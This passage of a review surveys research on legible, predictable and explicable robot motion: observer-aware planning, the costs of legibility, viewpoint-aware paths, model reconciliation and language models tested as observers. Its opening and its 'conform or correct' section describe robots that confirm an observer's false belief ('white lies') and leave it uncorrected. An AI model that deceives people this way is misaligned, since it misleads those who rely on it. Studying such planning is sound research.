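A robot can be explicable by confirming an observer's false conclusion, whereas it is legible or predictable only if the observer reaches a true one. The block-stacking robot did this when it moved the heavy block as though it weighed no more than the others. Sreedharan and colleagues say one could call such plans "white lies". In a milder version, the robot considers only plans that are optimal for it and picks the one that best fits the person's expectations, which they describe as a lie by omission.

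### Rewarding the robot for what the observer believes

A robot also needs a way to find plans with these properties when its actions don't always work. The standard tool for planning under uncertainty is the *Markov decision process*, which specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each result and a reward for each step. *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) introduces the observer-aware Markov decision process (OAMDP), in which the reward also depends on what the observer believes.

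The belief $b$ assigns a probability to each *type* θ that the robot could be, such as a robot with a particular goal or ability. After the robot takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and ends up in $s_{t+1}$, the belief becomes

$$b_{t+1}(\theta)\;\propto\;\hat{T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,\theta)\;\hat{\pi}(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\;b_t(\theta)$$

Here $\hat{T}$ is the probability the observer assigns to that result, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the probability they assign to a robot of type θ choosing that action. The observer assumes the robot chooses roughly efficiently, following the familiar rule $\hat{\pi}\propto\exp(\beta Q^*)$, where $Q^*$ is the highest total reward the robot can expect after the action.

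In one maze, a robot's first step south has a probability of about 0.08 if it is heading for goal A and 0.05 if it is heading for goal B. An undecided observer who saw the robot go south would raise the probability of A from 0.5 to about 0.6.

The robot's behavior depends on what it is rewarded for. For legibility, it loses reward when the observer's belief is far from the truth, and for explicability, it loses reward when the observer thinks it is acting at random. The reward can also depend on what the observer believes about the robot's abilities. If the observer doubts that the robot can handle an oddly shaped block, the robot picks the block up and puts it down again before starting work. With no other objective, it might keep doing this to remove any remaining doubt. Adding a reward for explicability gives it a reason to stop.

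Such plans can be very hard to compute. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state is enough to determine the best action, but in an OAMDP the reward depends on the observer's belief, which depends on everything the robot has done so far. Miura and Zilberstein prove that, with a Bayesian observer and a limited number of steps, deciding whether the robot can reach a given total reward is *PSPACE-complete*. Problems in this class can be solved with a manageable amount of memory, but no known method solves all of them in a manageable time. The problem is still *NP-hard* even if each action has only one possible result and the robot may react only to the current state.

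These results describe the worst case. In Miura and Zilberstein's simulations, an exact algorithm failed to solve some maze and driving problems within an hour and 2 gigabytes of memory. An approximate method, which tries many random continuations, improved on the ordinary plan in every problem but one, where the ordinary plan was already the best. Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein (2024), in *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs*, developed further approximate methods that divide the observer's possible beliefs into a grid.

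Planning would be harder still if the robot and the person each reasoned about the other. Miura and Zilberstein show that this larger problem reduces to an OAMDP under five assumptions, including that the observer only watches, that the robot knows how the observer interprets what they see, and that both can see everything relevant. One-sided modeling therefore makes the robot's problem easier too, but only by leaving out part of the interaction. They admit that a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car is not really passive, but consider passivity a reasonable assumption for planning.

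They did not test people's reactions. An earlier paper on legible planning with uncertain actions, *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (2021), reports only initial evidence that people interpret legible behavior better.

### When the observer misses things

Lepers and colleagues drop the assumption that the observer sees everything. Their robot tracks what the person has been able to observe and works out what they would conclude from it. It can then choose a route through the person's field of view if being seen there would clear up their uncertainty. But the robot must know exactly what the person has observed, which is a lot to assume about someone like the hallway walkers who were answering questions on a phone.

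The extension also handles predictability better. An OAMDP can represent t-predictability only by treating every possible plan as a separate type, and the number of plans grows exponentially. Lepers and colleagues instead have the observer make a new prediction at every step. The robot's reward is

$$R=\text{pred}(a)-1$$

where $\text{pred}(a)$ is 1 if the robot's action is the one that the observer considers most likely and 0 if it isn't. If several actions tie for most likely, the observer picks one of them at random, so with two tied actions $\text{pred}(a)$ is one-half for each. The robot thus tries to make the observer wrong as seldom as possible. It earns nothing extra for making them confident, since an action that the observer expects with 99% probability earns the same as one that is barely ahead of the alternatives.

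Another extension lets the robot send messages as well as act. *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein) treats both as ways to influence the observer's belief.

### Legible plans from standard software

An ordinary planner may be enough to produce a legible plan. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2021) generate many ordinary plans for the robot's goal and then pick a legible one.

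Their method works with PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems. An existing program produces up to 200 different plans for the goal. To estimate what an observer would infer from the actions so far, the method compares two costs for each possible goal:

$$\text{rationality}=\frac{\text{cost of the cheapest plan}}{\text{cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions}}$$

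If a goal normally takes 10 actions but would take at least 12 given what the robot has already done, the ratio is 0.83. The higher the ratio, the more probable the goal. The method scores each plan by how close the observer's estimate is to the true goal, averaged over all steps, and subtracts a penalty for length.

Persiani and Hellström tried this on nine standard planning problems, with ten versions of each and four candidate goals. The table shows five of the problems, for an observer who sees every action. Each number is the chosen plan's value divided by the shortest plan's, so a length of 2 means the chosen plan is twice as long.

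| Problem | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Length, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The results varied widely across problems. On the campus problem, a plan 10% longer was 32% more legible. In intrusion detection, none of the candidate plans was more legible than the shortest one, even though Persiani and Hellström write that they could always make a plan more legible by making it longer. On the blocks problem, the method chose plans six times as long as necessary, because the robot could raise its score by repeating the same actions in a loop.

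The legibility figures come from the same observer model that selected the plans, so a score of 2.44 does not mean people would recognize the goal more than twice as often. A person watching a robot stack and unstack the same blocks might well decide it had broken down, but the model has no "something else" hypothesis to cover that conclusion. Persiani and Hellström leave tests with people to future work.

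## What does legibility cost, and when is it worth it?

The planner that had a robot stack and unstack the same blocks made its plans six times as long as necessary, which is too much extra work just to make the goal clearer. Most drawbacks of legibility are smaller and easier to overlook, and some affect the people nearby instead of the robot. Whether legibility is worth these drawbacks depends on what the observer can do with the information.

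### What legibility costs

A longer path takes more time only if the robot can't speed up to compensate, as with the slow arm in *Legible Shared Autonomy*. It can also spare the person a detour. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, the social momentum robot did 23% of the work of avoiding a collision with attentive walkers, compared with 14% for the plain robot.

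Legible planning takes extra computation because the robot has to consider goals it isn't pursuing. *Legibot* first plans a path to every person the robot might be approaching. It then looks for a path that resembles the one to the real target and differs from the others. The robot also has to find those people and estimate which way the target person is facing. The original processor in Pepper, the researchers' humanoid robot, was too slow to do all this in real time. They added a faster computer, a depth camera, a laser scanner and a battery to power them.

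Much of that hardware was for detecting people and obstacles, which many robots need to do anyway. Signaling can take little extra computation. All five hallway robots compared 250 candidate movements 20 times a second, whether or not they signaled.

Legible motion can also bring the robot closer to obstacles, since a path that bends away from the wrong goal may bend toward a table. *Legibot* combines distance to obstacles, smoothness and legibility in one weighted sum, so a high weight on legibility can lead the robot to pass too close to an obstacle. A designer could prevent this by setting a minimum distance that every path must keep, however legible it is.

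The last drawback is that legible motion can surprise people, mainly those who already know the goal. An early bend gives them no new information and may look like a mistake, though Dragan and Srinivasa's trust region limits how odd it can get. In the hallway, a robot could also surprise people by breaking a custom. Robot and walker passed on the same customary side in 69% of encounters, but the fixed-side robot, whose side was random, went against the custom about half the time, and one walker called it "aimless".

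### When an early start saves time

Suppose the robot fetches a cup while its partner gathers the tea, and the order is complete when both have finished. The partner can start only after recognizing which cup the robot is reaching for. The team's completion time is

$$T=\max(R,\;r+a)$$

where $R$ is when the robot finishes, $r$ is when the partner recognizes its goal, and $a$ is how long the partner's own part takes.

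Suppose the predictable robot finishes after 6 seconds and its partner recognizes the goal after 4. The legible robot takes 6.6 seconds, but its partner recognizes the goal after 2.7.

| Partner's part takes (s) | Team time, predictable (s) | Team time, legible (s) | Effect of legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 0.6 s slower |
| 2.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 | None |
| 3 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 0.4 s faster |
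| 5 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 1.3 s faster |
| 10 | 14.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 s faster |

When the partner's part takes 5 seconds, the robot finishes first either way, so the partner's 1.3-second head start shortens the task by the same amount. When it takes 1 second, the partner finishes first either way and waits longer for the cup.

Legible motion saves time only if a partner working with the predictable robot would finish later than the legible robot does. Here that requires $4+a>6.6$, so the partner's part must take more than 2.6 seconds. At the tea counter, all the robot's reaches took equally long, but the robot was still slower than its partner, so the partner's early start saved little time.

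The saving also depends on how ambiguous the predictable reach is. If the cups stood so far apart that the partner recognized the target of that reach after 2.8 seconds, legible motion could save at most 0.1 seconds, and only if the partner's part took more than 3.8 seconds.

For legibility to save time, the partner's work must also depend on the robot's goal. Someone who spends 5 seconds wiping the counter can start immediately, whichever cup the robot is reaching for, so the team finishes at 6 seconds with the predictable robot and 6.6 with the legible one. Recognizing the goal early doesn't help either if the partner needs the cup in hand before starting. A 5-second job then ends at 11 seconds with the predictable robot and 11.6 with the legible one.

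The formula leaves out hesitation and mistakes. A partner who recognizes the goal 1.3 seconds sooner but spends a second looking back to check saves only 0.3 seconds. Mistakes, however, can favor the legible reach. Suppose one partner in five misreads the predictable reach, fetches the wrong tin and needs 4 extra seconds to correct the mistake, while nobody misreads the legible reach. Even with a 1-second job, the predictable team's average then rises to 6.6 seconds and it loses its advantage.

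Time pressure may matter as well, but the evidence is only suggestive. Among the distracted hallway walkers, the reduction in acceleration beside the social momentum robot was about twice as large at faster walking speeds (0.25 m/s²) as at slower ones (0.12 m/s²), though this difference between speeds was not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, it may be because people in a hurry have less time to sort out a misunderstanding.

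### Legible leaders in simulated teams

A task that one agent can't finish alone is a useful test of these conditions. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) simulated pairs of agents, with no human participants, collecting six food items on a grid. Neither agent could pick up an item without the other. Only the leader knew the order of the items, so the follower had to infer the next one from the leader's movements.

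The researchers compared an efficient leader with a legible one, which earned reward for actions that pointed to its current target more than to the others. They ran about 250 simulations with each leader on each of seven grid sizes. Teams with the legible leader needed significantly fewer steps on five of the grids. On the other two, 5×5 and 8×8, the teams differed by about one step (39 versus 38, and 55 versus 54).

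The follower usually identified the next item sooner with the legible leader, by half a step to a full step per item on grids up to 8×8 and by roughly 8 to 17 steps on larger grids. Faria and colleagues describe the improvement as significant on every grid, but their p-value for the 5×5 grid is .08. On the 8×8 grid, the follower identified items significantly sooner, but the team hardly finished any earlier.

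In a second task, two hunters had to catch seven prey that moved away from them. On a 10×10 grid, teams with a legible leader caught them all in about 90 steps, compared with 113 for teams with an efficient leader. On a 15×15 grid, the legible leader's followers again identified the next prey sooner, but both kinds of team took about 135 steps. On a 20×20 grid, legibility didn't help followers identify the next prey sooner or help teams finish in fewer steps.

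Faria and colleagues suspect that on a large grid, an efficient leader's direct approach gives prey less chance to cluster, which would offset the benefit of clearer signals. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the drawbacks described above, since a detour does little harm unless the target uses the extra time to get away.

The follower was also an ideal audience because it watched every move and drew its conclusions with Bayes' rule, much like the observer assumed in the legible leader's reward. A person who looked away or expected different behavior would probably gain less.

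### Choosing how expressive to be

If the best amount of legibility depends on the task, a robot needs a way to adjust it. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* gives the designer a setting that ranges from −1 (most ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (most legible). A robot could keep the setting near 0 when its partner's job takes 1 second and raise it when the job takes 5 seconds.

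To build the dial, the researchers generated many curved paths to each goal and estimated how strongly each point on a path suggested that goal. If $x$ is the hand's position and $g^*$ the true goal, the penalty at each point is

$$\phi(x)=-\log P(g^*\mid x)$$

A point that leaves the observer undecided between two goals has a penalty of 0.69, while one that makes them 90% sure of the right goal has a penalty of 0.11. The researchers ranked the paths by total penalty, with early points counting more, and spread the ranks evenly from −1 to 1. One diffusion model learned to produce a path for any setting on that scale, and a second learned to turn the path into robot actions.

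At its highest legibility setting, the system was about as legible as the earlier Legibility Diffuser. On one task with a simulated arm, the system scored 3.88 for distance from the wrong block, Legibility Diffuser scored 3.85, and an ordinary diffusion model scored 3.05. All three reached the right block every time. Raising the setting made the paths steadily more legible by the researchers' own score.

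These were simulated reaches with two blocks and no human observers. The published results don't include path lengths or durations, so a designer can't tell how much longer or slower the motion becomes as the setting increases. The settings also only rank the paths, so moving from 0.5 to 1 may not help an observer as much as moving from 0 to 0.5, and the middle path may not be the one people expect.

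Evidence from human participants suggests that moderate legibility is often enough. In the simulated trials of *Legible Shared Autonomy*, participants thought the robot had understood their intention in 38% of trials with efficient assistance, 96% with moderate legibility and 99% with strong legibility. Both legible settings reduced steering effort, with no significant difference between them.

A robot can also vary how strongly it signals during a task. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the person starts with 60% of the control, which can fall to 20% only when the robot is more than 60% confident about the person's target and is getting close to it. The robot therefore takes the most control when it is least likely to be wrong, but a signal this late saves less time than an early one could.

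*Legibot* does not settle which weights to use. It warns that the penalty for resembling a path to the wrong person can make the robot zigzag, which adds distance and may confuse the people it was meant to help.

### Being predictable in traffic

When two robots meet at a junction, moving as the other expects may matter more than showing where they are going. They could plan together, each accounting for how the other would respond to every possible move, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of robots. *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (Chiva Gil, Jarne Ornia et al., 2025) instead has each robot plan separately and penalize plans that would surprise the others.

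Each robot already has a model for predicting other vehicles. It applies the same model to itself to estimate what they expect it to do, then minimizes

$$J=\sum_k\left[J_k+\gamma^k\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\Vert\,p_k)\right]$$

Here $J_k$ is the ordinary cost of step $k$, $q_k$ describes the planned position, and $p_k$ describes the predicted one. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is zero when the two match and grows as they become more different. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much predictability matters, and $\gamma$, which is less than 1, gives later steps less weight because the predictions will have changed by then.

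"Predictability" has a slightly different meaning here, because the observer may be wrong about the goal. In one simulation, the robot's goal was B, but the observer initially gave A a probability of 0.7. With a very high λ, the robot moved toward A to avoid surprising the observer. This strengthened the observer's mistaken belief and made B even harder to justify, and the robot never reached B. A legible robot would have tried to correct the observer.

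Moderate penalty weights brought large benefits in simulated traffic. Without the penalty, vehicles deadlocked in 30% of runs at a T-junction and 73% of runs at a lane merge, but they never deadlocked at either with it. They also traveled farther with a weight of λ = 2.5 than with λ = 5.

Chiva Gil and colleagues also measured how much the robots revised their plans from moment to moment. When robots swapped places in an open space, the penalty cut these revisions by up to about three-quarters. In traffic, revisions rose by more than half, which the researchers attribute to predictions that didn't follow the road closely. Another likely reason is that vehicles stuck in a deadlock have little to revise.

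It is less clear how much computation the method saves. In the place-swapping task, the prediction model itself computed a joint strategy for all the robots, and the published comparisons don't include computing times.

A final experiment placed one simulated car among recordings of human drivers. The table shows how often it collided and how far it traveled in 30 runs of each scene.

| Scene | Collisions, λ = 0 | Collisions, λ = 75 | Collisions, λ = 120 | Distance, λ = 0 (m) | Distance, λ = 75 (m) | Distance, λ = 120 (m) |
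|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing 1 | 43.3% | 0% | 0% | 74.5 | 68.4 | 55.8 |
| Crossing 2 | 86.6% | 0% | 23.3% | 75.8 | 55.4 | 37.5 |
| Intersection | 26.6% | 0% | 0% | 69.7 | 72.7 | 71.9 |
| Emergency | 53.3% | 0% | 0% | 61.4 | 68.9 | 60.1 |

The moderate weight eliminated collisions in all four scenes, though the car made less progress at both crossings. The high weight reduced progress further in every scene and brought some collisions back at the second crossing.

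Chiva Gil and colleagues suggest that the car became safer because it drove more like the people in the model's training data, which kept it in situations where the model could forecast the other vehicles well. The recorded drivers couldn't react to the car, so being easier for them to anticipate didn't make it safer. Showing that predictable driving also helps human drivers would require live participants.

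### Clear to whom?

A robot may take a longer path to make its goal clear, but its partner may still be unable to read the motion. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) describes a planner that designs motion for an observer in a particular place, accounting for objects that block the view and for the difficulty of judging distance. The planner projects the path and the possible goals onto the observer's field of view, then applies the efficiency assumption to that flat picture. In large user studies, the resulting motions were significantly more legible than motions planned for an observer who sees everything.

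Whether a longer path makes the robot's goal clearer depends on where the person is standing. Take the two cups from the earlier example, at (3, 4) and (−3, 4), and suppose that people see no depth and that C is the path length in their flat view. A person facing the robot across the counter sees the cups 6 units apart. After 1 unit of movement, the straight path gives the right-hand cup a probability of 0.77, and the sideways path gives it 0.88. A person at the end of the counter sees one cup directly behind the other, so the probability stays at 0.5 on both paths, and the longer, sideways path doesn't help them.

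*Legible Robot Pointing* similarly found, in three user studies of robots pointing at objects, that the benefit of legibility depended on where the observer stood. The planner put the pointer wherever it made the target clearest, regardless of efficiency, and this never made the target harder to identify.

A moving robot also has to stay in sight. *Legibot* assumes that a person has a 120-degree field of view. It ignores any part of the path outside that field and penalizes the robot for leaving it. In its online study, viewers identified the robot's target significantly more often during the first and second quarters of the path, but not during the third (p = .53).

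Making a robot's path more legible to one person can make it less legible to others. *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* describes a study in which 300 people watched first-person videos of restaurant robots whose paths were tailored to different observers. *Legibot* summarizes this line of work as showing that a personalized path makes the intended observer's guesses more accurate but may make other people's less accurate.

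*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) extends the mathematics to several observers. The planner calculates legibility for each observer from only the part of the path they can see. It then adds up the scores, weighted by how much the robot is meant to inform each observer. It improves a path by repeatedly trying 100 slightly altered versions.

In one scene, a cooperative observer could see only part of the area. One path curved away from the wrong goals, which would have made it the most legible to someone who saw the whole area, but it also left this observer's view. It scored 0.333, no better than a random guess among three goals. A straight line scored 0.440 because it stayed in view longer, and a path planned for this observer's view scored 0.452.

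The gain over the straight line was small because the planner's two aims conflicted. To stay in view, the robot had to move more toward the wrong goals. The researchers don't determine how long it should stay in view, and their planner's paths became more extreme the longer it ran. The scores were computed for an area without obstacles, so we don't know whether people would notice a difference of 0.012.

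None of the published scenes has two cooperative observers, although that is the usual situation in a restaurant or kitchen. Adding the two observers' scores could also hide an unfair result, because a path that scores 0.9 for one person and 0.3 for the other has the same total as one that scores 0.6 for both. If either person could walk into the robot's way, a designer might prefer the second path, or maximize the lower score.

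## What must the person still know about the robot?

A robot's motion can mislead people even when its planner allows for where they are standing, because their conclusions also depend on what they already believe about the robot. To infer its goal from its movement, they have to believe that it has one. They also need a list of its possible goals, a sense of what counts as an efficient way to reach each one, and a rough idea of what its body can do. Legible motion relies on these beliefs, and the two-cup example shows what happens when one of them is wrong.

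### Confident mistakes at the tea counter

Most people readily assume that a moving robot arm has a goal. But someone who has just seen a technician working on the arm might initially think that "something else", such as a test routine, is as likely as either cup. If the hand then moves 1 unit straight toward the right-hand cup, this person gives that cup a probability of 0.41. If it moves 1 unit sideways instead, they give that cup a probability of 0.34, and "something else" rises to 0.55. The exaggerated reach is less legible to them than the direct one because the bend makes both cups less plausible.

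A goal missing from the person's list is more dangerous. Suppose there is a sponge at (4, 3), also 5 units from the hand, but the person considers only the cups. After the robot moves 3 units straight toward the sponge, the person is 97% sure it is going for the right-hand cup. If it had moved the same distance straight toward that cup, they would have been 96% sure, so they are slightly more confident when they are wrong.

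Dragan and Srinivasa point out that what people think a robot can do also affects which goals they attribute to it. Suppose the right-hand cup is a heavy mug and the arm looks weak, so the person starts out thinking there is only a 5% chance that the robot will reach for it. One unit of sideways movement raises that to 15%, and 3 units raise it to 57%. If the person had ruled the mug out completely, no movement would change their mind, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability, which would be zero.

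The person also needs to know how the robot's body moves to interpret the path of its hand. If the stiff elbow described earlier makes the hand start 1 unit to the left on its way to the right-hand cup, a person who imagines a human arm will be 77% sure of the wrong cup.

A person who is wrong about what the robot is trying to minimize may find its behavior confusing without inferring any particular goal from it. This happened in Zhang and colleagues' study to people who didn't know that some of the blocks were heavy.

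### Five people imagine one reach

Real observers vary more than these examples suggest. After HERB's viewers disagreed about which reach to expect, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people with no technical background how they thought HERB would reach for the target and why. Each of the five imagined a different reach.

One person expected HERB to reach from the right because they thought its hand was so big that it would otherwise knock over the other object. Another expected the same motion because they thought the robot would be more careful than a human. A third thought HERB was too stiff to reach naturally and expected it to move one joint at a time, so that its hand would follow two straight lines meeting at a point on the right. The fourth expected HERB to grasp the bottle from above because that would suit its hand better. The fifth expected it to push against the other object for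 support.

Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that each person had a different cost function in mind, and that a predictable robot would have to adapt to its particular observer. Five interviews can't show how common any of these ideas is. Everyone interviewed assumed that HERB would do something sensible to get the bottle, given the body they thought it had, but they disagreed about what that body was like and what HERB would be careful of.

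Three of the five expected the hand to come in from the right, roughly as in HERB's legible reach. Someone who saw that reach could identify the goal correctly but still keep a false theory of the robot. The person who expected caution would probably think the wide swing confirmed this, although a legible planner will also steer the hand close to a wall if that makes the goal clearer. They might then stand somewhere that only a careful robot would avoid.

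### Does goal-reading count as a model?

Arguably, none of this amounts to modeling the robot in any demanding sense. People already have the habit of inferring goals from actions. Dragan and Srinivasa cite Kamewari and colleagues (2005), who found that infants of six and a half months attributed goals to a humanoid robot. An adult at the tea counter needs to know little more than the infant does, mainly which cups the robot might reach for. Even an adult who expects the wrong path can benefit from seeing the hand move away from the wrong object. If this counts as a model of the robot, the adult had it before meeting the robot and can use it with other robots.

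The opposing view is that legible motion relies on the person's model of the robot and cannot supply it. A bend to the right indicates the right-hand cup only to someone who already has both cups in mind and thinks the bend would waste effort if the robot were reaching for the left one. The experiments gave people much of this knowledge in advance. Participants at the tea counter knew that the robot would take the two front cups first, and the online participants in Fisac and colleagues' study practiced finding short routes before they watched a robot do it.

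The first view seems right about the belief that robots pursue goals, which almost everyone already holds. It is less convincing about the list of goals and the limits of the robot's body. Those depend on the particular robot and job, and someone has to explain them if they aren't obvious, though a sentence may be enough.

### Learning a robot by watching it

People might pick up the missing knowledge by watching the robot for a while. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) found that this does make the robot's motion more predictable, but that the benefit depends on how natural the motion is to begin with.

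In one experiment in Dragan's thesis, 25 online participants watched HERB reach for a bottle in 13 places on a table, beginning with the simplest reaches. They were told to try to learn how it moved. Before and after this training, they took a test with six situations. In each, they imagined the reach, watched three videos, and picked the one that matched what they had expected, or "none". Only one video showed the motion that HERB's planner would produce. The three motions differed by at least 20 centimeters at the hand or the elbow, so a wrong choice could matter to someone standing nearby.

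Participants picked the right video 62% of the time before training and 77% of the time afterward (p = .0035). Random choice would have been right 33% of the time. In situations from the training examples, accuracy after training was 84%, so people still missed about one in six of the reaches they had watched HERB perform. They did not improve when the bottle stood in places at the limits of the task, which the training had left out. This is only weak evidence that the learning fails to transfer, because accuracy did not differ significantly between the types of situation.

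Nobody took the test twice without the training, so some of the gain may have come from practice, although participants never learned which answers were right. After training, they rated their confidence in predicting HERB at 5.76 out of 7 but still got almost a quarter of the test wrong.

Another experiment used less natural motion. HERB's usual planner penalizes speed equally in every joint. Dragan changed this by giving each joint its own weight in a matrix $W$:

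$$C_W[\xi]=\int \dot{\xi}(t)^{T}\,W\,\dot{\xi}(t)\,dt$$

Low weights for the shoulder and high ones for the wrist made HERB move its shoulder more and its wrist less, contrary to how people reach. Some of this motion never became highly predictable, even after people had watched more than twice as many examples. Watching therefore seems to help least when a robot doesn't move like a person, which is when people most need to learn about it.

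Familiarization can also make people overconfident. A person who correctly predicts three reaches out of four may stand where the fourth will hit them. In a third experiment, familiarization made people significantly more comfortable working or standing next to HERB, but many of them moved closer than was safe. Dragan suggests that less predictable motion might be safer in some situations because it discourages people from getting too close.

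Better teaching might help. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) draws on a classroom-tested theory of learning, which holds that people grasp the limits of a concept by comparing examples of it with things that aren't examples. On this view, familiarization is partly just repetition, and people also need to see movements the robot would *not* make. HERB's trainees saw such movements during the tests, but nobody told them which ones they were.

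### Explaining the difference

A robot can also tell people what they don't know. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes *model reconciliation*, in which the robot compares its own model of a task with its estimate of what the person believes, then explains enough of the difference for its plan to make sense to them.

The example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple over. To someone who doesn't know this, tucking the arm looks like a wasted step. If that person is controlling the robot, they may leave the step out. The book includes a photograph of a Fetch that fractured its head in this kind of accident.

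Suppose Fetch has to carry a block to another place. It picks up the block, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. The person doesn't know three facts: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The shortest adequate explanation is the first fact alone, because once the person knows it, they can think of no better plan than Fetch's.

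But this explanation stops working if the person later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso. They will then expect a separate step to lower it, and Fetch's plan will look wrong again. The robot could instead explain that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. This takes two facts, but nothing else the person might learn about Fetch would undo it. Finding the smallest explanation of either kind can take a lot of computation, because the robot may have to search through every combination of differences between the two models.

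The book also describes a study in which people judged a simulated robot's routes through a building and could ask about details missing from their floor plan. Most judged correctly whether the routes were possible and optimal, and most found the explanations useful and easy to understand. Most people can read a floor plan, but the limits of a robot's joints may be harder to explain. The method also assumes people work out the best plan from the facts they have, which the book admits isn't always true.

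### Conform or correct?

A robot that knows a person holds a false belief can also choose a plan that fits that belief. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* gives the example of a robot crossing a damaged building while a commander outside follows its progress on an old map. The commander expects the robot to take a corridor that is blocked, and wrongly thinks fire has closed its best route. A third route leads through rubble, which both know the robot can remove with some effort.

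To decide, the robot minimizes

$$\alpha\,C(\pi)+\beta\,C(\mathcal{E})+\gamma\,C_{\mathcal{IE}}$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the cost of the plan, $C(\mathcal{E})$ is the cost of the explanation, and $C_{\mathcal{IE}}$ is a penalty for how odd the plan still looks after the explanation. The Greek letters are weights.

Suppose, for example, that the best route takes 10 minutes, the rubble route takes 14, and the commander thinks the blocked corridor would take 4. Suppose also that all the weights are 1 and the penalty is the number of minutes by which the robot's route seems longer than the best one the commander knows of.

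| Plan | Total if each fact costs 2 | Total if each fact costs 6 | Total if each fact costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best route, explain both facts | 14 | 22 | 34 |
| Rubble route, explain that the corridor is blocked | 16 | 20 | 26 |
| Rubble route, explain nothing | 24 | 24 | 24 |

When explaining takes little effort, the robot fully corrects the commander's understanding and takes its best route. When explaining takes moderate effort, the robot says only that the corridor is blocked, and clearing the rubble is then the best plan the commander can think of. When explaining takes a lot of effort, the robot goes through the rubble without explanation, leaving the commander to wonder why.

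But a single explanation can save the robot a detour on every trip. If explaining each fact adds 12, the totals over ten trips are 124 for full correction, 152 for partial correction and 240 for saying nothing. A robot therefore has more reason to correct someone it will work with for a long time than someone it will meet once.

The formula also leaves out what the commander might do because of a false belief. If the robot says nothing, the commander still thinks the corridor is open and may send a rescuer into it. A designer who cares about this risk would have to add another term for it.

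Legible motion is closer to conforming to the person's expectations, because the planner takes the person's idea of efficiency as given and shapes the path to suit it. The person infers the robot's goal correctly but keeps any mistaken beliefs about its elbow or how cautious it is.

### Finding out what people expect

Both strategies require the robot to know what the person believes. One way to find out is to learn the observer model from people's guesses. *SLOT-V* proposes doing this with a neural network $V$ that scores how strongly each position $r$ on a path $\gamma$ suggests a goal $g_i$. Adding up the scores along the path gives a total for each goal, and the totals become probabilities:

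$$s_i=\int_\gamma V(r,g_i)\,dt,\qquad P(g_i\mid\gamma)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match how often people guess each goal.

So far, learning from people is only a proposal. The researchers trained the network on 100,000 simulated paths and tested it on separate sets of 10,000. All the labels came from four existing legibility formulas, not from human guesses. The network agreed with Dragan and Srinivasa's formula about 94% of the time on new paths in familiar scenes, and about 90% of the time when the objects stood in new places. These results show that the network can imitate the formulas, but not that it can improve on them, which is the reason for learning from people.

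The network needed about 10,000 labeled paths to reach 80% accuracy, which the researchers concede is too many for people to label by hand. For comparison, Wallkotter and colleagues' study of legibility formulas used 640 people and covered eight reaches.

The network scores each goal without considering the other objects, which helps it work in new scenes but also limits what it could learn from human guesses. One person expected HERB to reach from the right because another object was in the way, and the network could not represent that expectation. Training on many people's guesses would also produce a model of an average observer, who may not resemble any of the five people interviewed.

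### Language models as stand-in observers

A language model might make collecting guesses unnecessary. The robot would describe its plan in words and ask the model how a person would see it. *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo in this role.

They wrote 20 short situations. For each one, the model had to judge whether an observer would find a robot's behavior explicable, legible, predictable or, in some cases, deliberately unclear. One hundred people answered the same questions. On the plain versions, GPT-4's accuracy was close to theirs, and people generally agreed with its explanations.

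Verma and colleagues then added the sentence "The human observer can not see the robot acting in the environment," which made "can't say" the correct answer. GPT-4 got 19 of the 20 situations wrong. It also did worse when they added irrelevant details. When they asked it the same question ten times, it switched between yes and no, but this failure is less informative because they had turned up the setting that makes its answers random.

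They conclude that the models have no theory of mind. That is a broad conclusion to draw from 20 situations, but a robot's designer has a narrower reason to worry, because GPT-4 failed to track what a person can see, which an observer model has to do.

The tests used late-2023 versions of both models, which have since been replaced, so the failure rates don't show how a current model would perform. The method is still useful for testing newer models, by changing what the observer can see and checking whether the answer changes too.

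Verma and colleagues also used video to compare people with a version of GPT-4 that could process images. Twenty people watched a real Fetch robot pick up a block and move toward one of two destinations. When the researchers blurred the robot, 75% of the viewers correctly answered that they couldn't tell whether its behavior was legible. GPT-4's output stated that it could not see the robot, but its answer about legibility was still wrong.

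## What changes when the person knows the robot is signaling?

A person can read legible motion without knowing that the robot planned it for them. Someone who believes the robot is signaling can infer more from the same movement, but can also make worse mistakes if that belief is wrong.

### Four levels of reasoning

Each level of reasoning builds on the one before it:

1. An **efficient robot** takes the easiest path to its goal and ignores anyone watching.
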